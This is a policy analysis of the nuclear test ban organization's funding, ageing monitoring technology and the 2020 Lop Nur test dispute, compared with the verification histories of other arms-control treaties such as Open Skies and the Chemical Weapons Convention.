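Something similar happened in 2007. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States owed $38 million and had lost its vote in the Commission, and that the CTBTO had warned it could not complete the network without the money. The network is still incomplete, but it grew considerably in the following years, with 286 facilities in place by February 2013. This is a reason not to take today's warnings entirely at face value. However, a halt in construction would have left the existing stations working, whereas a halt in replacements now would gradually shut them down.

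### Which costs come from the delay

Most of the replacement costs would exist even if the treaty had entered into force in 1998, because equipment such as digitizers wears out whether or not a treaty is binding. With the treaty in force, the organization would need the same stations and perhaps more noble gas detectors, so the nine missing ratifications do not explain the whole cost.

The clearest cost of the delay is renewing equipment that has no real use until the treaty enters into force. The Commission is already renewing some of its on-site inspection equipment, including infrared instruments, although inspectors can so far use it only for tests, training and exercises.

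Monitoring stations are different because they are useful before the treaty enters into force. They detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, for example. If the Commission had waited to build them until entry into force looked likely, it would have saved the cost of equipment that has since worn out, but it would have had no data from those tests and might not have been ready in time.

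Staying ready for an unknown date also raises costs, because the secretariat cannot let less important equipment run down and replace it shortly before entry into force. The published budgets do not separate these costs from ordinary upkeep, so the total cost of the delay is unknown.

### Should states keep paying for an interim body?

Thomas DiNanno criticizes the current arrangement in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, a report for the Hudson Institute, and points out that the supposedly interim Commission has existed for nearly three decades. He puts the US contribution at $29 million a year and argues that the United States has no obligations under a treaty it has not ratified. He also objects that the United States pays for its own stations through the Defense Department while helping to pay for other countries' stations through the Commission, which he calls double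 billing.

DiNanno doubts that the money buys much security, since North Korea's weapons programme has continued, China's arsenal is growing, and Russia has modernized its own. He also complains that states can interfere with the stations they host. He writes that a Russian station shut down in 2019 after a failed test of a nuclear-powered missile, and the US State Department reported in 2020 that China often blocks data from its stations. He wants the United States to attach clear goals to its support, rather than end it entirely, and to recover most of the cost of its own stations from the CTBTO.

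Some of these objections have little to do with the treaty not yet being in force. Even after entry into force, a test ban would limit the development of new weapons but would not stop a country from building more of a type it has already tested. A host state could also still switch off its station, but other members could then hold it to a binding obligation and, if they suspected a test, request an inspection.

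The secretariat replies that not paying now will cost more later. A neglected network would be expensive to restore, especially if spares and suppliers disappear in the meantime, and the treaty requires it to be working at entry into force. This is a better argument than the need to protect a "billion-dollar investment", as Floyd calls the network, because money already spent is not by itself a good reason to spend more. The decision should depend on whether future monitoring is worth its future cost.

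Delaying replacement does not always cost more. The secretariat delays replacing parts that have proved reliable, and it acknowledges that it has so far succeeded in extending the life of major equipment. The case for replacing parts on time is strongest for those that fail often or whose failure would take a station offline for months. Judging that case for the whole network would require comparing the costs of on-time and late replacement, and no such comparison appears to be public.

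The disagreement also depends on how much states value the network before the treaty is binding. A government that values the data today has a reason to maintain the stations even if it thinks the treaty will never enter into force, while one that does not value the data and expects no progress on ratification would save money by letting the stations wear out. DiNanno is closer to the second position, although he concedes that the network may have some value to the US military.

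### Would entry into force secure the money?

States do not always pay for verification on time, even when a treaty is in force. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies a treaty that has been in force since 1997. In November 2026 it was missing about a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, according to The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). It had also used up an €8 million reserve. Its head, Sabrina Dallafior, asked every part of its secretariat to pause operational activities from 1 December and review the plans for 2027 (TASS, 2026). The pause affected work in Syria, where inspectors had found chemical weapons that the former government never declared.

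The United States was again the main cause of the shortfall. By October it had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution. The remaining €13.6 million was about two-thirds of the money missing in November. The OPCW was short of a larger share of its budget than the CTBTO had been at the end of 2025, even though the chemical weapons treaty has bound the United States for decades.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in some 180 countries, has the same problem. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the United States and China account for 45% of the Agency's budget and increasingly pay late. In June the Agency's head warned that without significant payments soon it would be unable to meet its legal obligations. Members that fall more than two years behind can lose their voting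 rights, much the same penalty the United States suffered at the CTBTO in 2007.

These cases show that a binding treaty does not protect a verification body when its largest contributor is unwilling to pay. Entry into force could still make a difference to the CTBTO, because all three shortfalls have much to do with the policy of one US administration. The test ban treaty cannot enter into force without US ratification, and a government that had just persuaded the Senate to approve it would probably pay its dues for at least a while, although a later government might not.

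## Better detection methods and harder targets since 1996

The secretariat often has to replace worn-out station equipment, and installing newer and better models has helped to modernize the stations. The data centre's software has been slower to improve, and most of the new inspection equipment has so far been useful only for exercises. Even better equipment is limited by radioactive xenon from factories that make medical isotopes and by the possibility that a state could muffle a very small test.

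### How a noble gas system detects a test

A nuclear explosion splits atoms of uranium or plutonium, and some of the fragments turn into radioactive forms of xenon. Xenon reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep through cracks in rock that would trap particles. If it reaches the surface, the wind may carry it to a monitoring station days later.

The station pumps in air, removes the water and carbon dioxide, and passes the rest over a material such as charcoal that traps xenon. Ten cubic metres of air contain less than one cubic centimetre of xenon. The system releases the trapped gas into a detector, which counts radioactive decays for several hours. Many designs count only decays in which an electron arrives together with a gamma ray or X-ray. Natural radiation seldom produces such a pair, so counting only pairs removes most false counts.

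Four forms of xenon matter for the test ban, and they decay at different rates. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days and xenon-135 one of about nine hours. Bombs and reactors produce the four forms in different proportions, so analysts can use the ratios to judge where the gas came from. They have to be quick, because after three days two-thirds of the xenon-133 remains but less than half a percent of the xenon-135.

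### What the new xenon detectors add

The draft specification requires a system that can detect one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air, with each sample collected over at most 24 hours. A becquerel is one decay per second. At the minimum pumping rate, a day's sample comes from about ten cubic metres of air, so at that concentration it would produce only about one decay every 100 seconds.

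The first-generation systems did better than this. The Swedish SAUNA system took a sample every 12 hours and the French SPALAX every 24, and both could typically detect a few tenths of a millibecquerel per cubic metre. The latest SAUNA has a similar or lower detection limit but needs only six hours to collect a sample.

Shorter sampling matters because a plume of xenon may pass quickly. If one crossed a station in six hours, a 24-hour sample would mix it with 18 hours of clean air and reduce the measured concentration to a quarter. A six-hour sample could catch it almost undiluted. It would also give a more precise arrival time, which helps analysts trace the air back to its source with weather models.

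The CTBTO is introducing the new systems gradually and installed five in 2025. That year, 32 of the 40 planned noble gas systems were in place, counting both old and new ones. It is also updating its analysis software to handle the new French model. The laboratories are further behind. Only five of the 16 are certified for noble gases, compared with 14 for particles.

### Xenon from medical isotope production

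Hospitals use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive substance, for millions of scans a year. It comes from molybdenum-99, which most producers make by irradiating uranium in a reactor for several days and then dissolving it. Dissolving the uranium releases xenon. Because the uranium is irradiated only briefly and processed soon afterwards, this xenon can resemble xenon from a bomb more closely than power-reactor xenon does.

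Isotope producers can release enough xenon to be mistaken for a nuclear test. A one-kiloton fission explosion eventually produces roughly 10¹⁶ becquerels of xenon-133, most of which would normally stay underground. If a thousandth leaked out, the release would be 10¹³ becquerels, about as much as the largest isotope producers have released in a day. A station downwind of one of these producers could therefore detect xenon regularly without any nuclear test.

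This is a case of target change, although part of the change was in what people knew. Producers were already making medical isotopes in 1996, but no worldwide network measured how much xenon was in the air or how much it varied. More sensitive detectors alone do not solve the problem, because they also pick up more of the civilian xenon.

The CTBTO has been studying this background since 2008, in a project funded by the European Union and now also by Japan. It measures xenon with three transportable systems at Horonobe, Mutsu and Fukuoka in Japan, and uses the data to develop better ways of recognizing suspicious detections. Producers could also trap the gas until it decays, and after 53 days only a thousandth of the xenon-133 would remain. But the treaty does not require this, so the secretariat depends on producers' cooperation.

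### Rewriting the data centre's software

The data centre received its first software in 1998. By 2014 the centre had replaced so many parts of it without an overall design that the software contained duplicated code and outdated technology and was increasingly hard to maintain. *IDC Reengineering Phase 2 & 3 (RP2 & RP3) Cost Estimate Summary* (Prescott and Harris, 2014) describes a plan to rewrite the software in three phases.

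The first phase improved individual components and was nearly finished by then. The second was to define the requirements and design a new architecture by the end of 2016. In the third, programmers would build the system between 2017 and 2020, replacing about 80% of the existing software, and hand it over in 2021. The new system was meant to last at least 20 years.

Prescott and Harris estimated that the second and third phases would cost $126.0 million if the data centre did the work alone. Sharing the work with the US Air Force, which was modernizing a similar system, would reduce the cost to $44.9 million, assuming the two systems could have three-quarters of their software in common. Both were early estimates, set high enough to have an 80% chance of covering the actual cost. Prescott and Harris worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which expected to do much of the design.

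The project is now at least five years behind that schedule. According to the CTBTO, the implementation phase began in 2019 and was due to reach major milestones in 2026. The cost so far does not appear to be public. If the requirements date from 2014, as planned, they are already twelve years old, and the replacement is still not complete.

The secretariat has adopted at least part of the cheaper option. The United States supplied a new interface for the analysts, which 25 national data centres helped to test, and Norway supplied software for checking the smallest event the network could detect at a given time. Such help saves money, but it makes the system depend on governments that could withdraw their support, including the United States, which has not ratified the treaty.

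### NET-VISA and waveform matching

The data centre normally detects a signal by comparing the average strength of ground motion over a short period with the average over a longer one. A computer then builds a list of events that could explain the arrival times at different stations, and analysts review it. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform crosscorrelation* (Kitov, 2026) reports that about 60% of the events in the final bulletin come from this automatic list. Analysts find the rest in other ways, including searches from scratch, so a better list could save them a lot of work.

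NET-VISA is a machine-learning program that produces a list of events by comparing the probabilities of different explanations for all the signals together. It accounts for where events usually happen, how their waves travel and how reliably each station detects them. It rates a possible event as less likely if a nearby station should have recorded it but did not.

In 2025 Working Group B approved NET-VISA's bulletin as the new starting point for the analysts, and no government had to ratify the change. The program uses long-term records to estimate how likely an event is in each place, so it might give too little weight to an explosion where earthquakes are rare. The analysts' own searches remain a useful safeguard against this.

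Waveform cross-correlation can find even weaker events. It compares new signals with the recording of an earlier event at almost the same place, because waves that follow the same path tend to have the same shape. Kitov reports that in earlier studies, analysts who used this method confirmed 50% to 70% more events than the official bulletin contained. He has worked on the method for more than a decade and may favour it, but the extra events met the data centre's own criteria.

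Cross-correlation works best at old test sites, where there are recordings to compare with. A state willing to build a new site could avoid this comparison by testing there. The data centre is preparing to use cross-correlation in expert technical analysis, a special study of an event that the Protocol provides for, but has not made it part of its routine search.

### Equipment for inspections that nobody can request yet

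The secretariat has also been modernizing its equipment for on-site inspections. In late 2024, it ordered a prototype system for measuring argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an underground explosion strike calcium in the rock. The system was still being designed at the end of 2025. Canada agreed to provide two imagers that show the direction gamma radiation is coming from. The secretariat upgraded its equipment for the first flight over an inspection area so that four inspectors can record observations at once.

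In late 2025, experts tested several methods of finding underground cavities at a cave system in Slovakia. One was distributed acoustic sensing, which uses an optical fibre as a long row of vibration sensors. With technical help from China, they used it in an active seismic survey, in which inspectors create small vibrations and record how these travel through the ground.

The largest test of these preparations took place in Namibia. The CTBTO (2025) scheduled it for 10 October to 20 November 2026, after Sri Lanka withdrew as host. It was only the third full field exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. About 250 experts took part, with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026). In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik planned for an inspection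 area close to the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres.

Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the exercise's organizers wrote a fictional scenario and placed evidence in the desert, without using any nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, while others played the inspected state and the states that had requested the inspection. The role-playing matters because a real inspection would depend on negotiation as well as instruments.

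A rehearsal in Hungary in 2024 was much smaller. According to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise In Hungary* (2024), it covered 382 square kilometres and had an inspection team of 40, the most the treaty allows. Twelve years had passed since the last full exercise, long enough for many experienced people to leave. The secretariat now has about 236 trainees and stand-in inspectors from 74 states, some of whom must pass refresher tests to stay on its roster.

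No evaluation of the Namibia exercise appears to be public yet. Even a good result would leave some questions unanswered, because the inspected state in an exercise has agreed to take part and has no real test to hide.

### Did the network get better at locating tests?

Judging by North Korea's six declared tests, the monitoring network seems to have improved greatly. According to Pérez Campos, it located the first test to within an area of 880 square kilometres and the sixth to within 109.

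| Test | Magnitude | Facilities installed | Stations that detected it | Area of location estimate (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.08 | 180 | 22 | 880 |
| May 2009 | 4.51 | 252 | 61 | 265 |
| February 2013 | 4.92 | 286 | 96 | 181 |
| January 2016 | 4.82 | 301 | 102 | 193 |
| September 2016 | 5.10 | 302 | 108 | 153 |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 304 | 134 | 109 |

However, the explosions also became much larger. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the ground motion, so the 2017 test produced nearly 100 times as strong a signal as the 2006 test did. By the formula the National Academy of Sciences used for hard rock, the 2017 test's yield was about 450 times that of the 2006 test. The old network would also have located an explosion of that size much better than it located the first test.

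The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 make a fairer comparison, because their magnitudes differ by only 0.1. The network gained 15 facilities between the two tests. Six more stations detected the 2016 test, even though it was slightly smaller. However, the area of its location estimate was 12 square kilometres larger. Pérez Campos notes that the analysts used 83 stations to locate the 2016 test, compared with 88 in 2013.

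The network was therefore about as good at locating a test of this size at this site in 2016 as in 2013. It may have improved between 2006 and 2009, when it gained 72 facilities, but the magnitude also rose, so the table cannot show how much the network improved. The table also does not measure improvement elsewhere in the world or in recognizing whether an event was an explosion.

Floyd told Kommersant that the network can now detect an explosion of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, half the original goal of 1,000 tonnes. His figure is more cautious than the threshold of about 100 tons in the recent paper on machine learning and fission yields. It is unclear how much of the gain came from new technology, since the Academy already thought in 2002 that the spacing of the stations allowed monitoring well below one kiloton.

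### The dispute over 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur, its western test site, on 22 June 2020. DiNanno, the critic of CTBTO funding, made the accusation as US undersecretary of state for arms control. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also accused China of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China hid its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock.

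Floyd replied the same day, in a CTBTO statement (2026), that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time and that later analysis had not changed that finding. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna cited his statement as proof that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026).

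The US government gave more details on 17 February, when Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that an IMS station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. He said it was almost certainly a single explosion and did not look like a mining blast or an earthquake (Landay, 2026, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*).

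In a second statement from the CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. Both were far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion, and he said these data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence. This weakens the Chinese argument, because the lack of a recognizable nuclear test in the data does not prove that no test took place.

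The Norwegian institute NORSAR also examined the signal. Its head of seismology and verification, Ben Dando, told NPR that the ratio between different types of wave was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and was recorded at a single station (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He thought a natural event was still possible. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the US claim.

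The two events are hard to interpret. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes that an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity could cause two jolts. Ordinary earthquakes could also do so. The CTBTO's coordinates for the events are about 59 kilometres apart. If those were exact, one event could not be the collapse of a cavity left by the other, but the locations of such weak events may well be too imprecise to rule this out.

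Evidence from other methods has not settled whether the alleged test took place. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving visible signs.

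Kitov used cross-correlation to search the network's data for the region and found 30 possible events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most of the 30 occurred at times of day that suggest mining or other industry. No analyst had yet reviewed the detections, and Kitov did not know the time of the alleged test when he wrote. His results do not identify the two events at 9:18.

### What a magnitude of 2.75 could mean

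The Academy's formula for explosions in hard rock can also convert the reported magnitude into a yield:

$$Y = 10^{(2.75 - 4.45)/0.75} \approx 0.0054 \text{ kilotons}$$

The estimated yield is about 5.4 tonnes of TNT, assuming an unmuffled nuclear explosion packed tightly into the rock. If China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a cavity, the actual yield would have been larger by the same factor that the cavity weakened the signal.

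| Assumption | Muffling factor | Implied yield |
|---|---|---|
| No muffling | 1 | 5 tonnes |
| Long cavity similar to a tunnel | 5–10 | 27–54 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 110–220 tonnes |
| Best result on record, in a salt dome | 70 | 380 tonnes |

The factors for tunnels come from Kitov, who draws on chemical explosions, and the others come from a 2012 National Academies report that Liang cites. All the yields are rough, because an error of 0.25 in the magnitude would change each by a factor of about two, and the formula is based on explosions that were mostly much larger. Yeaw's figure may also use a different magnitude scale.

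How much a test can be muffled depends heavily on the type of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez say that Lop Nur is well suited to muffling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang writes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock, which would make the factor of 70 unlikely. The known tunnels may not run through salt even if the site is in a salt lake, so the lower factors seem more plausible for a test in those tunnels.

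The signal could therefore have come from an explosion of 100 or 200 tonnes, but only if the explosion was nuclear and the muffling worked well. The magnitude is not enough to establish either condition, because a five-tonne explosion, a muffled nuclear test and a small earthquake could all produce a signal of this size.

Such small tests could still be useful. According to the 2012 report, explosions below 100 tons can help with safety tests and the development of simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve some weapon designs. Tests too small for the network to detect therefore matter for security, even though a state would learn less from them than from large ones.

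### An outdated design or an accepted limit?

The dispute mostly reflects a limit that the designers accepted in 1996. They aimed to detect unmuffled explosions of about one kiloton. The network can now detect 500 tonnes, which corresponds to a magnitude of about 4.2 under the formula. An event of magnitude 2.75 is about 30 times weaker. Floyd told Kommersant that the network would probably become more sensitive but could never detect yields close to zero, because it was not designed to.

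The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested muffling with nuclear explosions before 1996, and Kitov writes that seismologists outside the Soviet Union did not notice one of the Soviet tests. He estimates that a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide a one-kiloton explosion. Even if muffling reduced the signal only fivefold, the explosion would look like one of 200 tonnes, which is below what the network can reliably detect worldwide. A state that tested this way would still risk discovery if radioactive gas leaked through cracks in the rock.

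The detection method also shows some sign of being outdated. An IMS station recorded the signals, but Kitov reports that the official bulletin for the region that day contains only one event, which occurred more than an hour later and had a magnitude of 3.87. He estimates that the bulletin is complete only down to a magnitude of about 4.0. Cross-correlation could lower this limit considerably. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two weapons-laboratory experts estimate that the limit at known test sites could be a few tons. That would be low enough to detect an event like the one in 2020, but showing that it was nuclear would be harder.

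Nuclear testing may also have changed since 1996. Lop Nur's ten documented tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), and the monitoring network would easily detect tests of that size today. A state that still wanted to test in secret would therefore have a reason to keep its explosions small. In that case the network would have achieved much of its purpose by preventing larger tests, but the remaining tests would be harder to detect.

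The United States is working on the problem separately. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Better methods from this work could help the CTBTO if the United States shares them.

The treaty's designers did not expect seismometers to resolve every case, so they provided for consultation and, if necessary, an on-site inspection when a small event looked suspicious. Inspections are unavailable because the treaty is not in force. The lack of inspections has probably prolonged the dispute more than ageing equipment has.

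An inspection might not have settled it either. The largest permitted search area, drawn as a circle, would have a radius of about 18 kilometres, too small to include both of the CTBTO's locations. The United States would have had to help narrow the search with its own intelligence and win 30 votes in the Executive Council. It would also have had to act quickly, because argon-37 has a half-life of about 35 days. By the time DiNanno made the accusation public, more than 58 half-lives had passed since June 2020, so inspectors would have had to rely on longer-lasting evidence, such as the cavity.

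## How other treaties' verification designs fared before entry into force

The test ban treaty has gone unusually long without entering into force, so its problems may not be typical. The table compares it with five other treaties, two of which took effect fairly quickly.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Interim period |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear forces) | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 10 months |
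| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Treaty on Open Skies | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 9 years 9 months |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 10 December 1982 | 16 November 1994 | 11 years 11 months |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 16 years 5 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | More than 30 years |

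New START's verification system had little time to go out of date before the treaty entered into force. The treaty also followed START I, a similar treaty that had been in force for 15 years, so New START's negotiators knew from experience which inspection procedures worked.

The table can mislead about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The Arms Control Association dates its entry into force to 1990, but the United States and the Soviet Union said they were observing its limit long before that.

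### Open Skies and the end of film

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The aircraft may carry optical cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners that show heat, and a radar that works through cloud. The treaty limits the detail each sensor may show (30 centimetres for the cameras) and requires every sensor to be commercially available to all members. Optical cameras must record on black-and-white film.

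The negotiators had considered digital sensors, which American satellites had carried since the 1970s, but Russia was behind in the technology and objected to including them as a category. According to *Open Skies*, a history published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Western governments agreed to list video cameras instead because that would allow digital cameras later.

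The treaty also made such a change fairly easy. A commission of all the members can update the types and capabilities of sensors by consensus. These updates are not amendments under Article X, so no legislature has to ratify them. Adding a sensing technology under the test ban treaty, by contrast, takes an ordinary amendment.

The commission began work in 1992, before the treaty entered into force, because the signatories applied some of its provisions provisionally. The paragraph on updating sensors was not among them, so the commission had no clear authority to replace film. It could settle details that the text had left open, and it used that authority quite freely. In 1992 it adopted a looser definition of resolution than the treaty's own, under which a "30-centimetre" camera could separate objects only if they were about 60 centimetres apart. The signatories also held trial flights,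 and Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, counts more than 400 before the treaty took effect.

The treaty could not enter into force until 20 states had ratified it, including every state with a large quota of flights. By mid-1995, 22 states had ratified it, but Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had not. Russia's military feared espionage, and a stand-off between parliament and President Yeltsin delayed ratification further. Yeltsin submitted the treaty to parliament in 1994, but Russia did not ratify it until April 2001, after he had left office.

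Film was only starting to go out of date by then, since the first large digital camera for commercial mapping had appeared in 2000. Most of the ageing happened after entry into force. In 2005, according to OSCE's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), the aircraft still used camera technology from the 1960s, the working group on sensors had not functioned for over seven years, and the commission's decisions on video, infrared and recording media were about to expire.

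The group started meeting again in February 2005. It invited seven manufacturers to present their cameras, and it tested procedures in workshops before writing them into decisions. The commission approved specifications for digital cameras in May 2010. By then Kodak had announced that two of the three types of film it made for Open Skies would no longer be available, so the film-based system was becoming hard to maintain as well as outdated.

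Members were slow to use their new freedom to switch from film to digital sensors. Simmons (2010), in *Transition to the Digital Future*, told the review conference that most of them had no definite plan to give up film, mainly because of the cost. He chaired the sensor group and favored the change, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. The first digital mission took place in July 2014, twelve and a half years after entry into force, using a Russian camera system that the United States had taken eight months to approve. The United States ordered its own system in 2016 and expected to certify it in late 2020 or early 2021, but left the treaty in November 2020.

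The need for consensus also slowed the commission down. Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether Cyprus could join, an issue unrelated to cameras, and according to Spitzer their dispute paralysed the commission from January 2011 to July 2012.

The delay in ratification therefore explains only a little of the problem with film. Film was a reasonable choice in 1992, and the treaty provided a way to replace it. It mattered more that the technical group stopped meeting and governments were slow to buy cameras. But the group's last session before the gap was in 1997, when Russia had still not ratified the treaty, and the group might have kept meeting if its members had expected entry into force soon.

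The negotiators deliberately limited the detail of the images, so that a flight would reveal a tank but not the antenna on it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that commercial satellites offer images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, finer than the treaty permits. Better satellites reduce what the flights add, but they don't make the limit a mistake. Spitzer thinks the flights are still worthwhile, because both sides can trust the images and one flight can photograph 30 to 50 military sites for less than the satellite images would cost.

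### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the missing yields

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Verification had little influence on the choice of that limit. According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. The US defence secretary then insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits. Timerbaev writes in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both governments also wanted an agreement to strengthen détente.

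To check the limit, analysts estimated a test's yield from its seismic magnitude. Their formula had the same form as the National Academy of Sciences' later one for hard rock, but with a correction for the rock under each test site. Most of the American data behind the formula came from Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites weakens them much less, so without a correction the formula overestimates the yields of Soviet tests. The United States had already seen how large this error could be in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska.

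The best way to find the right correction was to learn the true yields of some Soviet tests. The treaty's original protocol required each side to supply the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct area, but only upon ratification. The US Senate twice failed to complete ratification. Several senators said they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, but the data that would have helped to reassure them could come only after they had voted. President Carter had also set the treaty aside to seek a complete ban instead. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after they began observing the limit.

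A poor correction led to false suspicions. In 1977 a US scientific panel agreed that the formula needed adjusting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, tests close to the limit were likely to look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best correction, a few estimates still came out above 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine say that all of them were within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union had kept to the limit.

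Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining different types of seismic wave. If $Z$ independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of $K$, the factor for all of them together is

$$F = e^{\ln K / \sqrt{Z}}$$

If a method of estimating yield has an uncertainty factor of two, 95% of its estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods would reduce the factor to about 1.5 and narrow the range to 100–225 kilotons. But combining the methods worked best with stations inside the Soviet Union, and such stations seemed unlikely in the 1970s.

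The Reagan administration asked for a different method, CORRTEX, which measures how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The administration predicted that it would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could do nearly as well. The two countries tried both methods on an American test that year. Press reports put the CORRTEX reading at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS said that distant seismic stations had measured 140, as planned. The CORRTEX reading was within the method's expected error, but it was awkward for the US government.

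The renegotiation lasted from 1982 to 1990. The new protocol allows both methods. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that seismic monitoring applies to tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons.

Van der Vink and Paine blame the delay mostly on politics. In their view, the Reagan and Bush administrations did not want further limits on testing and used doubts about verification to avoid them. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it needs the testing state's cooperation and so cannot find secret tests. They clearly favour a complete ban, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had set up seismic stations around a Soviet test site. But a former Pentagon official wrote much the same in 1988, shortly after leaving office, saying that some people in the government regarded CORRTEX's limitations as virtues.

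Poor design was also to blame, since the protocol made the calibration data depend on ratification. The seismic methods themselves improved during the wait, and by 1990 the Soviet Union had accepted on-site measurements and foreign seismic stations on its territory, which later made a complete ban easier to verify.

By the time the new protocol took effect, the two countries could check the limit much better, but it constrained them less. Both sides had been free to test above it for almost two years after signing, and the United States used the time to test new warheads with two to seven times the permitted yield. More accurate missiles later reduced the need for such large warheads.

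### The Chemical Weapons Convention and Novichok

The preparatory commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention started work in February 1993, a little over four years before the treaty entered into force. It drafted inspection procedures, selected equipment and trained inspectors. The treaty needed ratification by any 65 states, so no single state could block it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set entry into force for 180 days later, so the secretariat knew when its inspectors had to be ready. They began inspections in June 1997.

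The equipment does not seem to have aged much in four years. The treaty's lists of chemicals, known as schedules, had a more serious gap. They determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they left out the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed from the 1970s onwards. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme's existence in 1992, a few months before the treaty opened for signature. Because the lists were incomplete from the start, a shorter interim period would not have helped.

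Using Novichok as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, listed or not. This broad ban kept the treaty's main rule up to date despite the gap in its technical lists.

States filled the gap only after Sergei and Yulia Skripal were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the treaty's lists. The treaty allowed such changes through a simplified procedure, which the test ban's negotiators had used as a model for their own. Russia objected and made its own proposal, so the question went to the annual conference of member states. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, with changes to Russia's, and the new lists took effect on 7 June 2020.

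The change took about 20 months from the first proposal, which is quick for arms control, but that proposal came more than 21 years after the convention entered into force. The procedure was easy, but it was of little use until governments wanted to use it. They may have held back because listing the chemicals publicly would also draw attention to their composition.

### Seabed mining rules rewritten before they applied

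States rewrote the Law of the Sea Convention's seabed-mining rules before they had ever applied, though these rules are not a verification system. Part XI of the 1982 text put mining on the deep seabed, beyond any country's jurisdiction, under an international authority with its own mining company. Private companies would have had to share their technology on certain terms, and production limits would have protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

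Much of the trouble with the seabed mining rules in Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea came from the original bargain, which lacked the support of the countries most likely to mine. The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982 because of Part XI, and most other industrial countries also stayed out while it was waiting for ratifications. Later changes also made the rules look outdated. Negotiators had expected seabed mining to become profitable soon, but by 1990 metal prices were too low for that, and many governments had become more favourable to free markets.

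The UN Secretary-General began informal consultations in 1990. The 60th ratification, in November 1993, set the date of entry into force and gave the negotiators a deadline. The General Assembly adopted a new agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before that date.

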